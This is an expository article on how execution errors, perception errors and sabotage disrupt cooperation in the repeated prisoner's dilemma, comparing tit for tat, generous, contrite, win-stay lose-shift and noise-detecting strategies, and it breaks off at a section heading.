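# Errors and sabotage in cooperation between autonomous agents: why few remedies are general

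## What can disturb cooperation, and what a general remedy would have to do

Autonomous agents cooperate when each makes its own decisions and all end up better off than if each had looked after only itself. The agents can be people, firms, states or computer programs. In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, the prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of why such cooperation is hard to get and easy to lose. Much of the research on errors and sabotage starts from this model.

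### The prisoner's dilemma and its repetition

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. Two players choose at the same time either to cooperate or to defect. The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
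| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, if B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A should defect whatever B does, and B should defect by the same reasoning. They get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each by cooperating. The dilemma can arise without crime or bad character. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each must decide whether to hand theirs over. Each would most like to have both caps, so each has a reason to keep their own, and the trade falls through.

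Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose that after every round the players meet again with probability *p* (game theorists call this the shadow of the future), and that B will answer a single defection by defecting in all later rounds. If A always cooperates, A can expect 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + …, which comes to 3/(1 − *p*). If A defects now, A gets 5 once and at most 1 in each later round, for an expected total of at most 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more. The threat then keeps A cooperating without B ever having to carry it out. According to one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same logic explains why people are more courteous in villages than in big cities and tip better in restaurants near home.

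The argument works only if the players don't know which round is the last. If both know, neither can be punished later for defecting in that round, so both defect. Defecting in the round before then carries no further punishment either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Some games also have no second round, and Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) give nuclear war as the example in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. Even when the future is long enough, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber point out in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* that two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing course alone.

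All of this assumes that B knows what A did. If B carries out a threat because it is mistaken about what A did, the damage is the same as if A had deserved it.

### Five disturbances

Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, use the everyday example of an unanswered e-mail, which can be extended to cover every disturbance that matters here. Ana has asked her colleague Ben for some figures by Friday, but by Friday evening she has received nothing from him.

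Perhaps the office network went down as Ben sent his reply. This is an execution error, in which an agent intends one action and another takes place. Or Ben's reply arrived on time but Ana's spam filter hid it. This is a perception error, in which the right action takes place but the partner sees a different one. Ben may also be a faulty member of the project, someone who departs from what the group agreed without aiming to do harm. For example, he may lose track of every deadline, including next Friday's. Or he may be a hostile member, who departs from the agreement in order to do harm, and be withholding the figures because he wants the project to fail. Finally, Ben may have replied, but a malicious third party, someone outside the project with access to the mail server, deleted the message. The intruder could also change the figures, or send Ana an insulting note in Ben's name and wait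 for her to answer it.

Ben might simply have preferred to let Ana do the work. This selfishness does not count as a disturbance, because it is the temptation built into the game, which the threat of retaliation exists to deal with. Ana's inbox would look the same in that case too. Engineers in one branch of computer science plan for Byzantine faults without guessing at motives. In a Byzantine fault, a member may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different members.

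The two kinds of error affect payoffs differently, though some researchers deliberately treat them as one. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, note that a badly executed move changes the outcome of the round, while a misperceived one does not. If both players mean to cooperate and A's move flips, A gets 5 and B gets 0. If B only misreads A's move, each still gets 3, but B goes on to punish a defection that never happened. B could detect this mistake from its own score, but in practice scores may be noisy too, and an agent that infers its partner's move from its score will then be wrong about both.

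Errors, as opposed to ill will, can be described mostly by one number, the noise level ε, which is the probability that an error changes any one action. With two players, a round passes without error with probability (1 − ε)². Suppose two players who both sincerely want to cooperate for ever use the unforgiving threat from the calculation above. The first error comes after about 50 rounds on average at a noise level of 1 per cent, and after about five at 10 per cent. They then stop cooperating for good. This is why Fudenberg and colleagues regard noise as a point against strategies that never forgive. Milder forms of retaliation, such as tit for tat, which copies the partner's last action, have problems of their own.

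### One event, several right answers

Ana cannot tell from an empty inbox which of these things happened. An agent usually sees the result of its partner's action and has to guess the intention. Asking is of limited help, because a colleague who says he was too busy or too ill to help may be lying.

Au and Nau give an example from the First World War. British and German infantry were standing in the open on their parapets during an informal truce when a salvo of shells came over from the German side. It hurt nobody. Both sides took cover and the British began to swear, and then a German climbed back up and shouted an apology, blaming "that damned Prussian artillery". The truce held. Au and Nau think it held because the apology fitted everything the German infantry had done before. That seems right but incomplete, because a German infantry that had tired of the truce could have shouted the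 same words, and the shells would have looked no different.

The guess matters because the right response to one cause is often the wrong response to another. An accident calls for forgiveness, since retaliation loses both sides points and corrects nothing. An agent that slipped, or whose partner misread a good action, should apologise, either in words or by continuing to cooperate while the partner retaliates. To do this, the agent must know that something went wrong, and models differ on whether it does. In some, the player who slipped knows it and the partner does not. In the game that Au and Nau study, neither player learns that a move has changed, so neither knows there is anything to apologise for.

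Retaliation makes sense against an agent that cares about its own future payoffs. It will not cure Ben's confusion about deadlines, and it can help a real saboteur. If the saboteur wants to hurt the partner, mutual defection achieves most of that aim by cutting the partner's payoff from 3 points a round to 1. A group does better to exclude a saboteur, or to take the work away from a member who is incompetent. Two players on their own do not have that option, because excluding the partner ends the cooperation. If a malicious third party is interfering, Ana should ignore the forged note and keep working with Ben, because retaliating against him would complete the sabotage.

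Mistakes of this kind have killed people. Van Lange and colleagues recall the South Korean airliner that strayed over the Soviet Union by mistake. Soviet forces shot it down with 269 people aboard, and Cold War tension rose sharply for a short time. Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe a case where the observer made the error. In Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down an allied British aircraft and killed both crew. Its operators had a minute to overrule the system, but they trusted it.

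The opposite mistake, excusing a real attack, is harder to illustrate because the victim may never find out. Hammond and colleagues argue that cooperation in many systems depends on first detecting hostile actions and then avoiding or punishing whoever took them. They add that failures in a network of agents are hard to locate, and that weak proof of identity lets an attacker make an innocent party look guilty.

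### Wrappers

One could build a better agent for each of these problems, but it takes less work to put a wrapper around an existing one. A wrapper is a procedure that changes an agent's inputs or outputs without changing the agent itself. Let *M* be the agent's strategy, a rule that turns the history *H* of the game so far into a next action. The wrapped agent plays *g*(*M*(*f*(*H*))), where *f* edits the history before the agent sees it and *g* edits the action before it is played. Either *f* or *g* can leave its input unchanged.

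Ana's spam filter is a wrapper around Ana. It protects her from forged and malicious messages, requires nothing from her, and needs very little information about her. Someone who writes a good *f* or *g* can therefore, at least in principle, fit it to agents that other people built, including agents whose inner workings nobody can read. But a wrapper can also introduce errors. In one version of the story, the filter hid Ben's honest reply, so a defence against malicious third parties caused a perception error. Unless a wrapper can ask someone, it has to judge from the same ambiguous record that the agent would have had, so it can intervene wrongly or miss a real problem.

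### Four tests of generality

A remedy may work very well in the setting where its inventors tried it but be of little use elsewhere. Four questions help distinguish such a remedy from a general one.

A general remedy should also be tested on agents it was not designed for, including both the agent it protects and the partners that agent will meet. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers often check whether an agent copes with new environments, but must also check whether it copes with new partners, since an agent that does well among others who share its objectives may fail when one of them is malicious. They also warn that a negotiating agent trained against too narrow a range of opponents can become catastrophically overconfident. Still, no remedy can be expected to win everywhere, because no single policy is best against every partner. Always defecting is best against partners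 who never react to earlier moves, while always cooperating is best against partners who cooperate until the first defection and then never forgive. A general remedy therefore has to help across a wide range of agents and do little damage outside that range.

A general remedy should also work in other games. Errors are unusually easy to repair in the prisoner's dilemma because it has only two actions. If "defect" was a mistake, the player must have meant "cooperate". In a game with a hundred possible actions, knowing that the observed one was a mistake still leaves ninety-nine that the player might have intended. Van Lange and colleagues doubted on similar grounds whether even well-supported findings about reciprocity would carry over to larger groups, other payoff structures or short encounters. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, an essay from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which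 funds research on cooperation between AI agents, argues that language models respond strongly to how a game is worded and have probably encountered the classic games in their training data. A model may therefore cooperate in a classic game because it has learned about that game in training.

An agent that doesn't know the error rate has trouble judging whether a defection was an accident. Suppose Ben has cooperated for a long time, and Ana puts the chance that he has turned hostile at 1 per cent. Now she sees him defect. If the noise level ε is 5 per cent, an accident by a friendly Ben (0.99 × 0.05) is about five times as likely as a deliberate move by a hostile one (0.01 × 0.95), and she should forgive him. If ε is 0.1 per cent, the same defection, with the same prior opinion of Ben, is about ten times as likely to be deliberate as accidental. Ana can't measure ε just by counting defections,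 because a loyal partner with a 5 per cent noise level and a noise-free partner who deliberately defects in a random 5 per cent of rounds leave identical records. More noise also doesn't always justify more patience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits the case for forgiveness to low error rates. As ε approaches one half, a player can learn nothing about intentions from observed moves, and the best reply to random play is to defect every time.

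The remaining test is whether the remedy works against a saboteur who knows how it works. For example, a remedy might excuse every isolated defection, which is sensible if errors are rare and scattered. A partner who knows this can defect every second round and cooperate in between, averaging 4 points a round to the victim's 1.5, and all its defections will be excused. Smarter rules leave less room for this, but any remedy that tolerates a certain rate of error lets a hostile partner commit sabotage at roughly that rate unpunished. If the tolerated rate is 10 per cent, the victim's average drops from 3 points a round to 2.7, and the victim attributes the loss to bad luck. Hammond and colleagues suggest looking for ways to limit the harm an adversary can do while it stays undetected. They also reported in early 2025 that, as far as they knew, developers tested the security of the leading models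 only one system at a time.

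## Tit for tat when moves are sometimes flipped

Tit for tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Entrants submitted programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and every program played every other. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, cooperates first and then copies its partner's last action. It won the second tournament even though many entrants knew how the first had gone. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving programs running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the repeats. No moves were flipped in any of these matches. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1 per cent of moves at random, mean cooperation across the field fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and tit for tat dropped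 from first place to 28th out of 63.

### One flipped move

Suppose Ana and Ben both play tit for tat, and in round 2 an error turns Ana's cooperation into a defection.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects (by error) | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

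In round 3 Ben copies Ana's defection while Ana copies Ben's cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting, each in response to the other's last defection, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Nothing in the rule ends this cycle, because each player is responding to a real defection.

Only another error can change the pattern. In each round of the feud, one player is about to cooperate and the other to defect. If the error flips the defection, both cooperate and the feud ends. If it flips the cooperation, both defect and keep copying each other's defections, for 1 point each, until a further error returns them to the feud.

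In the long run, all four outcomes occur equally often. Without errors, tit for tat turns mutual cooperation into mutual cooperation, mutual defection into mutual defection, and each of the two lopsided outcomes into the other, so each outcome has exactly one predecessor. Errors then leave both moves unchanged with probability (1 − ε)², flip one particular move alone with probability ε(1 − ε), and flip both with probability ε². For any given outcome, the probabilities of reaching it from each of the four starting points add up to (1 − ε)² + 2ε(1 − ε) + ε², which is 1. If the four outcomes are equally frequent in one round, they are therefore equally frequent in the next. As long as ε lies strictly between 0 and 1, any outcome can follow any other, so this is the only distribution on which play can settle. Ana and Ben each end up cooperating half the time and averaging (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 =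 2.25 points, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins.

The noise level affects only how fast Ana and Ben's rate of cooperation falls towards one half. In round *n* the chance that a player cooperates is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ, where ε is the noise level. The excess over ½ halves about every 34 rounds at a noise level of 1 per cent, and about every 346 at 0.1 per cent. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, concluded that tit for tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels. That is true of long games, but in a game of 50 rounds with one error per thousand moves, Ana and Ben have a 90 per cent chance of finishing without an error.

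Van Lange and colleagues found that noise also made human participants cooperate less when their partner played strict tit for tat, and that a more generous partner could overcome this effect.

### Two well-timed flips

Random errors end feuds as often as they deepen them. A malicious third party, however, can choose which moves to flip, and it needs only two flips to make two tit-for-tat players defect for the rest of the game. It starts the feud by flipping Ana's cooperation in round 2. In round 3, Ben retaliates and Ana means to cooperate, but the third party flips her move again. Since both players have now defected, each copies the other's defection in every later round.

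In a game of 1,000 rounds, the attacker has changed two moves out of 2,000, a noise level of 0.1 per cent, and cut each player's payoff from 3 points a round to about 1. Random errors at ten times that level would flip about 20 moves and still leave each player with more than 2 points a round. The noise level is therefore the wrong thing for an agent to measure when it prepares for sabotage. The attacker does need to see the game and guess both strategies well, because making the second flip on Ben's move instead would have restored cooperation.

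When two tit-for-tat players move in turn, one flipped move is enough to end their cooperation. If Ana defects by accident, Ben responds by defecting, Ana does the same, and neither ever sees a cooperative move to copy. Neill (2001) studied this alternating version in *Optimality Under Noise*. It fits exchanges such as gift-giving, or vampire bats feeding a hungry neighbour.

### Forgiving at random

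Generous tit for tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but answers a defection with cooperation some of the time. Let *q* be the probability that Ana forgives in this way. If *q* is too high, Ben can profit by defecting, and in a long game he has two obvious ways to try. He can defect once and then cooperate while Ana decides whether to punish him. That earns him 5 points followed by an average of 3*q*, against 6 for cooperating in both rounds, so it does not pay if *q* is at most 1/3. Or he can defect every time, for an average of 5*q* + (1 − *q*) against 3, which does not pay if *q* is at most 1/2. Ana has to respect the lower limit. If *T* is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating against a defector, the highest safe rate of forgiveness is

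*q* = min{ 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*) },

which is 1/3 at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

If ε = 0.05 and both players forgive a third of defections, a player cooperates with probability 0.95 after meeting cooperation and 0.35 after meeting a defection. The 0.35 is the chance of forgiving without a slip (1/3 × 0.95) plus the chance of slipping while trying to punish (2/3 × 0.05). The long-run rate of cooperation *x* must then satisfy *x* = 0.95*x* + 0.35(1 − *x*), which gives 87.5 per cent. The average payoff is about 2.86, compared with 2.25 for two strict tit-for-tat players.

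Forgiveness also weakens the attack with two flips. Once both players defect, each forgives with probability 1/3 every round, and they return to mutual cooperation after a little over four rounds on average. The third party would have to keep interfering, which takes effort and gives the players more chances to notice. Forgiveness works the same way whether the original mistake was in execution or perception, because the player's response doesn't depend on what caused the defection.

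Molander held that a player can be this generous without risk of exploitation, and the formula supports this when the partner is trying to score points. But against a saboteur who always defects, a generous player gets only 2/3 of a point per round, while strict tit for tat would get 1. The safe rate of forgiveness also depends heavily on the payoffs. Conitzer and Oesterheld use a prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5, in which Ana could safely forgive two thirds of defections. With a temptation payoff of 5.9, she could safely forgive only about one in thirty. An agent that does not know how much its partner gains by defecting therefore cannot work out how often it can safely forgive.

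### Accepting the blame

In contrite tit for tat, a player who defects by mistake accepts the punishment rather than relying on the partner to forgive at random. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes the strategy using the idea of standing, which comes from the economist Robert Sugden. A player is provoked when they are in good standing and their partner is not. Players are in good standing after cooperating, or after defecting when provoked. Any other defection puts them in bad standing. A contrite player cooperates unless provoked.

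Suppose Ana defects by accident in round 2. She is now in bad standing and Ben is in good standing. In round 3 Ben defects because he has been provoked, and he keeps his good standing. Ana cooperates, since a player in bad standing cannot be provoked, and regains good standing. Both cooperate in round 4. The accident leaves each with 5 points instead of 6 over rounds 2 and 3. At ε = 0.05, if all errors are execution errors, two contrite players cooperate about 91 per cent of the time and average 2.90 points a round, slightly better than two generous players. A constant defector gains nothing from them after the first round.

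This strategy depends on both players agreeing about who did what. Suppose that in round 2 Ana cooperates but Ben sees a defection. In round 3 Ben defects, thinking himself provoked. Ana knows that she cooperated, so she thinks Ben defected without cause, and in round 4 she punishes him. Ben saw her cooperate in round 3 and considers the matter closed, so her punishment looks to him like a new offence. They are now in the same feud as two tit-for-tat players, each believing the other is at fault. Boerlijst and colleagues therefore call the strategy immune to errors of implementation but not of perception. It also fails in games like Au and Nau's, where a player who makes an error never finds out.

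A malicious third party will therefore leave Ana's action alone and forge what Ben sees. But Boerlijst and colleagues found a remedy for both kinds of error by replacing the rules of standing with simpler ones. The result is called Prudent Pavlov, a name that refers to a different family of remedies. It is also evolutionarily stable, which means that a population using it can resist the spread of other strategies.

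### Keeping what works

A player using win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats the last action if it earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0, so it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. Two players using this rule can recover from a mistake without knowing who made it. Ana's slip earns her 5 points, so she keeps defecting, while Ben gets 0 and switches to defection. Both now get 1, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the slip. If Ben instead misperceives Ana's cooperation as defection, recovery takes one round longer. He defects because he thinks he got 0, both defect in the next round, and both then return to cooperation.

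The repair is quick, but it leaves Ben much worse off. Over the two disturbed rounds, Ana collects 5 + 1 = 6 points, the same as cooperation would have brought her, while Ben collects 1 instead of 6. At the usual payoffs, then, Ana loses nothing by defecting on purpose, and she would gain if the temptation payoff were slightly above 5.

Constant defectors do better still against a win-stay lose-shift player, who cooperates and gets 0, switches to defection and gets 1, then switches back because 1 is also unsatisfactory. The defector averages 3 points a round and the win-stay lose-shift player half a point. Win-stay lose-shift also exploits unconditional cooperators. After one accidental defection, the win-stay lose-shift player earns 5 by defecting and keeps defecting until another error occurs. A third party can also hurt two win-stay lose-shift players, but only by interfering repeatedly.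 Flipping one move every second round holds them to an average of 1.75 points.

When two of these players meet at ε = 0.05, a formula in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and Wang, 2024) gives cooperation of 86.5 per cent and an average payoff of about 2.78. The table compares the four strategies when both players use the same one and all errors are execution errors. Its last column shows what each strategy earns in an error-free game against a player who always defects.

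| Strategy | Points the pair loses by one error | Cooperation at ε = 5% | Payoff at ε = 5% | Repairs perception errors? | Payoff against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 per round until another error | 50% | 2.25 | no | 1 |
| Generous (*q* = 1/3) | 3 on average | 87.5% | 2.86 | yes | 0.67 |
| Contrite | 2 | 91% | 2.90 | no | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 5 | 86.5% | 2.78 | yes | 0.5 |

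On these figures, contrition is the best remedy if errors occur in execution and partners are also contrite, but an agent can rarely count on either condition.

### The best remedy depends on the other players

Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, ran a computer tournament in which noise disturbed play. Tit for tat did rather poorly. The strategies that did well were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did.

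A strategy that gives more than it gets can win a tournament of this kind because the tournament adds up points and does not count wins. Suppose Ana plays generous tit for tat and Ben plays strict tit for tat at ε = 0.05. Ana cooperates about 83 per cent of the time and Ben about 79 per cent. She averages 2.69 points and he averages 2.86, so she loses the match. But she would have averaged only 2.25 if she had also played strict tit for tat, so her generosity raises her tournament total even though Ben finishes slightly ahead of her in the match.

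*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov using tournaments, simulated evolution and theory. A generous version of tit for tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, a contrite version did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without exposing the player to exploitation. Pavlov was not robust.

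How well contrition works depends on the other players. Suppose Ana plays contrite tit for tat and Ben plays the strict version. If Ana defects by mistake, she accepts Ben's punishment and cooperates, Ben copies her, and cooperation resumes. If Ben defects by mistake, Ana punishes him and considers the punishment justified. Ben copies it, Ana treats this as a new offence, and they keep retaliating. Contrition repairs only Ana's errors, so in a field of unadapted players about half the damage remains. Generosity works on errors by either player. But when all players are contrite, someone accepts the blame for every execution error, so the random forgiveness of a generous strategy only adds a risk.

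Ana thus has to know something about her partners that a single match may not reveal. She could learn it by, for instance, modeling how a partner normally behaves and judging each surprise against that model, but none of these simple strategies does this. Wu and Axelrod also defined noise as errors in implementing a choice. Their recommendation of contrition does not carry over to perception errors, because Boerlijst and colleagues showed that contrition fails when those occur.

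The tournament that Knight and colleagues revived offers some evidence against generosity. With 1 per cent of moves flipped, the winner was a program that had originally finished 47th. It cooperated 61 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 65 per cent and 70 per cent for tit for tat. Knight and colleagues take this as support for the view that cooperating slightly less than average is a good sign in noisy play. But they also note that the comparison is not quite fair, since many entrants would probably have built in forgiveness or error correction if Axelrod had announced noise in the rules. The result is therefore weak evidence against generous strategies designed for noise. In a second experiment, without noise, Knight and colleagues added a set of later strategies to the field, and generous tit for tat finished narrowly ahead of strict tit for tat, by 2.819 points to 2.812.

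They also entered the old programs in a much larger tournament of 272 strategies, some produced by machine learning. Tit for tat came 57th without errors and about 70th with errors of 1 or 5 per cent. Although the game and the opponents stayed the same, the error rate changed which of Axelrod's original entries did best. The best one at 1 per cent finished fifth overall, but it came 18th at 5 per cent, where a different original entry came third.

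### Longer memories

All these strategies react to little more than the last round. A longer memory might help them tell an accident from a habit, but the possibilities are hard to explore because there are 65,536 deterministic strategies that look back two rounds and 2⁶⁴ that look back three.

Neill looked for longer-memory strategies for the alternating game that would cooperate with copies of themselves despite noise, resist constant defectors, and exploit unconditional cooperators. Neill includes the third requirement because unconditional cooperators could otherwise spread through a population and leave it open to defectors. None of the common short-memory strategies met all three requirements, but a class with more memory, which Neill calls Firm Pavlov, did, and it was very successful in tournaments.

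The same work shows that a remedy can work in one version of a game and fail in another. When players move simultaneously, win-stay lose-shift repairs an error in two rounds. When they alternate, an error traps two such players in a repeating six-turn cycle with no mutual cooperation. Firm But Fair, which cooperates unless it was just the only one to cooperate, recovers at once in the alternating game but gets stuck in repeated retaliation in the simultaneous one. A strategy that works for Ana and Ben could therefore stop working if they changed the order in which they speak.

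Zhang and colleagues took a different route and analysed a family called All-or-None. These players cooperate only if everyone in the group has acted alike, all cooperating or all defecting, in each of the last *K* rounds. With two players and *K* = 1 this is win-stay lose-shift. For *N* players of the same kind, the long-run rate of cooperation is

ε + (1 − 2ε)[(1 − ε)ᴺ + εᴺ]ᴷ.

The bracketed term is the probability that no player falls out of step in a round, and the players need *K* such rounds in a row. At ε = 0.05, two players cooperate 86.5 per cent of the time with *K* = 1, 79 per cent with *K* = 2 and 60 per cent with *K* = 5. Cooperation is also lower in larger groups, at 59 per cent for ten players with *K* = 1.

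The longer memory does protect against constant defectors. An All-or-None player cooperates with a constant defector only once every *K* + 1 rounds, so the defector's average falls from 3 points per round at *K* = 1 to 1.67 at *K* = 5. But at *K* = 5, each honest mistake brings at least five rounds of punishment. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations of evolution, intermediate memory lengths became most common.

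They then proposed a more tolerant version. The player starts to cooperate after *K* rounds in step, and after *t* more such rounds it will overlook a single lapse. The partner must then complete another *t* rounds before the player will overlook the next one. For two players with *K* = 5 and *t* = 5 at the same noise level, their formula gives cooperation of about 77 per cent instead of 60. Zhang and colleagues report that the strategy protects the player well against constant defectors. But a partner who knows the rule could do better than a constant defector by defecting once after every five rounds of cooperation. It would average 3.33 points, and the tolerant player 2.5. Even a partner that isn't hostile has a reason to try this, since it earns more points than honest cooperation.

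### Errors that reach other players

So far, Ana and Ben have been the only players. In a larger group, one player's error or malice can damage cooperation between others who had nothing to do with it.

Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues modelled players who each play several repeated games at once (*Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, 2018). A player keeps a separate memory for each partner. Before each move, with a probability called the crosstalk rate, the memory of the current partner is replaced by the memory of whoever the player met last. For example, Ben defects on Ana, who has done nothing, because Carla has just defected on him. He may be passing on his treatment deliberately or confusing the two partners, and the model treats both cases the same way.

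If everyone else plays tit for tat, one constant defector eventually turns the whole group into defectors, no matter how low the crosstalk rate is or how the players are connected. In one simulation, Reiter and colleagues placed a defector in the middle of a five-by-five grid with a crosstalk rate of one half, and cooperation died out among the other 24 players. When those players forgave a third of defections, only the defector's neighbours suffered noticeably.

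Dense networks made containment harder. In groups of 16 with one defector, the forgiving players still earned more than the defector at crosstalk rates up to 0.85 if they stood in a circle, but only up to 0.41 if everyone played everyone. A player on a circle has only two partners, so the last one it met is often the current one, and crosstalk then does no harm.

Forgiveness stops a defector's influence from spreading, but it also raises the defector's payoff. When crosstalk is rare, a little forgiveness is enough to stop the spread, and the best amount rises as crosstalk becomes more common. Beyond a certain crosstalk rate, players can no longer stop the spread and do better to forgive less, which keeps the defector's payoff down. After an accidental defection in a group of well-meaning players, crosstalk speeds recovery, because each extra update of a player's memory is another chance to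 forgive. The best amount of forgiveness therefore depends on the crosstalk rate, the shape of the network and whether a defector is present, none of which a player can easily see.

The spread of information can also help cooperation, since a player who expects others to hear of a defection has more to lose by it. In *Maximal Cooperation in Repeated Games on Social Networks*, Moon and Conitzer studied games in which this news takes time to travel. If Ana defects on Ben, Carla may learn of it from him only later, and only then stop cooperating with Ana. Moon and Conitzer proved that each such game has a unique largest set of players who can cooperate forever in equilibrium, and they gave an efficient algorithm for finding it. They ran the algorithm on random networks while varying the value of cooperation and the weight that players put on the future. They rarely found that only some of the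 players could cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the cooperating set as jumping from all players to none while the parameters changed gradually.

A simplified calculation with the usual payoffs gives some idea why. Suppose a defector collects 5 points a round for *d* rounds before the others react, and 1 point a round afterwards. If *p* is again the probability of another round, cooperating is at least as good only when *pᵈ* is at least 0.5. With *d* = 1, *p* has to be at least 0.5, which is the threshold for two players who see every move immediately. With *d* = 5, *p* has to be at least 0.871, so a drop from 0.88 to 0.87 removes the incentive to cooperate for everybody who faces that delay. Where delays differ, the players with the weakest incentives stop cooperating first. Their neighbours then have less cooperation left to lose, so some of them may stop too.

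Moon and Conitzer also asked whether players would want to carry out the punishments that cooperation depends on, and in their experiments players did if the network was large enough. Their model has no flipped moves. In a noisy network, news of accidental defections would spread too, so faster news would strengthen deterrence but also spread the mistakes sooner. Conitzer and Oesterheld call repetition a rather brittle basis for cooperation because cooperation can collapse suddenly. If a network were close to the threshold for collapse, a saboteur could bring it down by delaying a few messages, without forging any moves.

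## A tournament entry that told accidents from intentions

Generous and contrite players follow a fixed rule when responding to a defection, whoever the partner is. Au and Nau, computer scientists at the University of Maryland, wanted a player to use what it learns about its partner during the game. If Ben has always cooperated in a certain situation and then defects, an accident is a plausible explanation unless he keeps defecting. Their program, the Derived Belief Strategy, applies this test to each unexpected move before planning its own.

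They entered it in a competition that Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organised in 2005, twenty years after Axelrod's work. The noisy category had 165 programs. Each program played every other in games of 200 rounds with the usual payoffs, and the organisers ran the category five times. Execution errors flipped 10 per cent of moves without either player's knowledge.

### Firm rules and suspect moves

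Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, called their method symbolic noise detection. It relies on the predictability of most successful programs for this game. Tit for tat, for example, never does anything surprising unless an error occurs.

Suppose Ana plays the Derived Belief Strategy. She distinguishes four situations, based on what she and Ben did in the previous round, and for each she keeps a rule that gives the probability that Ben will cooperate next. She starts by assuming that Ben plays tit for tat, then replaces this assumption with evidence from his moves. If Ben has made the same move the last three times a situation came up, she adopts a firm rule that he always makes that move there. (Three is the number in Au and Nau's illustration. A higher number makes her slower to learn but less likely to mistake chance for habit.) Where she has neither a firm rule nor a surviving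 assumption, she uses a weighted average of Ben's past moves in that situation, with each move losing a quarter of its remaining weight every round.

When Ben breaks a firm rule, Ana keeps the rule and starts a count. Each further violation adds one, and a single move that fits the rule sets the count back to zero. Until the count passes a threshold, she plays as if Ben had not changed. The version that did best in the competition used a threshold of four.

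Here is a short game in which Ben plays tit for tat and two errors occur.

| Round | Ana plays | Ben plays | How Ana interprets Ben's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | cooperates | cooperates | Firm rule: after mutual cooperation, Ben cooperates |
| 4 | cooperates | defects (by error) | Breaks the firm rule, count 1 |
| 5 | cooperates | cooperates | Fits the assumption that Ben copies her |
| 6 | cooperates | cooperates | Fits the firm rule, count 0 |
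| 7 | defects (by error) | cooperates | Fits the firm rule |
| 8 | cooperates | defects | Breaks the firm rule, count 1 |
| 9 | cooperates | cooperates | Fits the assumption that Ben copies her |
| 10 | cooperates | cooperates | Fits the firm rule, count 0 |

Ana loses three points because of Ben's error in round 4, but the error has no further effect, whereas a strict tit-for-tat player in her place would have started a feud. In round 7 Ana makes an error without knowing it, so Ben deliberately retaliates in round 8. Ana mistakes his retaliation for another accident and lets it pass, which is still the right response.

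Suppose that Ben defects in every round from round 11. His first defection breaks the firm rule about mutual cooperation. From round 12 the situation is different, because Ana cooperated and Ben defected in the round just before. After three defections in this situation, Ana has a new firm rule. It contradicts her assumption that Ben copies her, so she drops the assumption. She starts to defect after losing about four rounds.

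Sometimes a count passes the threshold before a new rule has formed. Ana then treats all the rules she has learned as assumptions, stops excusing surprises and starts collecting new rules. She keeps acting on the old rules until too many of them fail or a new firm rule contradicts one. Au and Nau made the change gradual because a sudden switch in Ana's play could upset a partner who was still willing to cooperate.

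Au and Nau expected a plain average of past behaviour to handle errors poorly on its own. With the weights they used, one defection after a long run of cooperation cuts the estimated probability of cooperation from 100 to 75 per cent, and errors often come close together. At a noise level of 10 per cent, they calculate, a 200-round game has an 84 per cent chance of containing errors in two consecutive rounds and a 16 per cent chance of containing three in a row. They also entered a program that learned by averages alone, which finished around 30th in three of the five runs and around 70th in the other two. That program also had its own rule for forgiving, so the comparison isn't clean, but the result is consistent with what they expected.

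### Looking sixty rounds ahead

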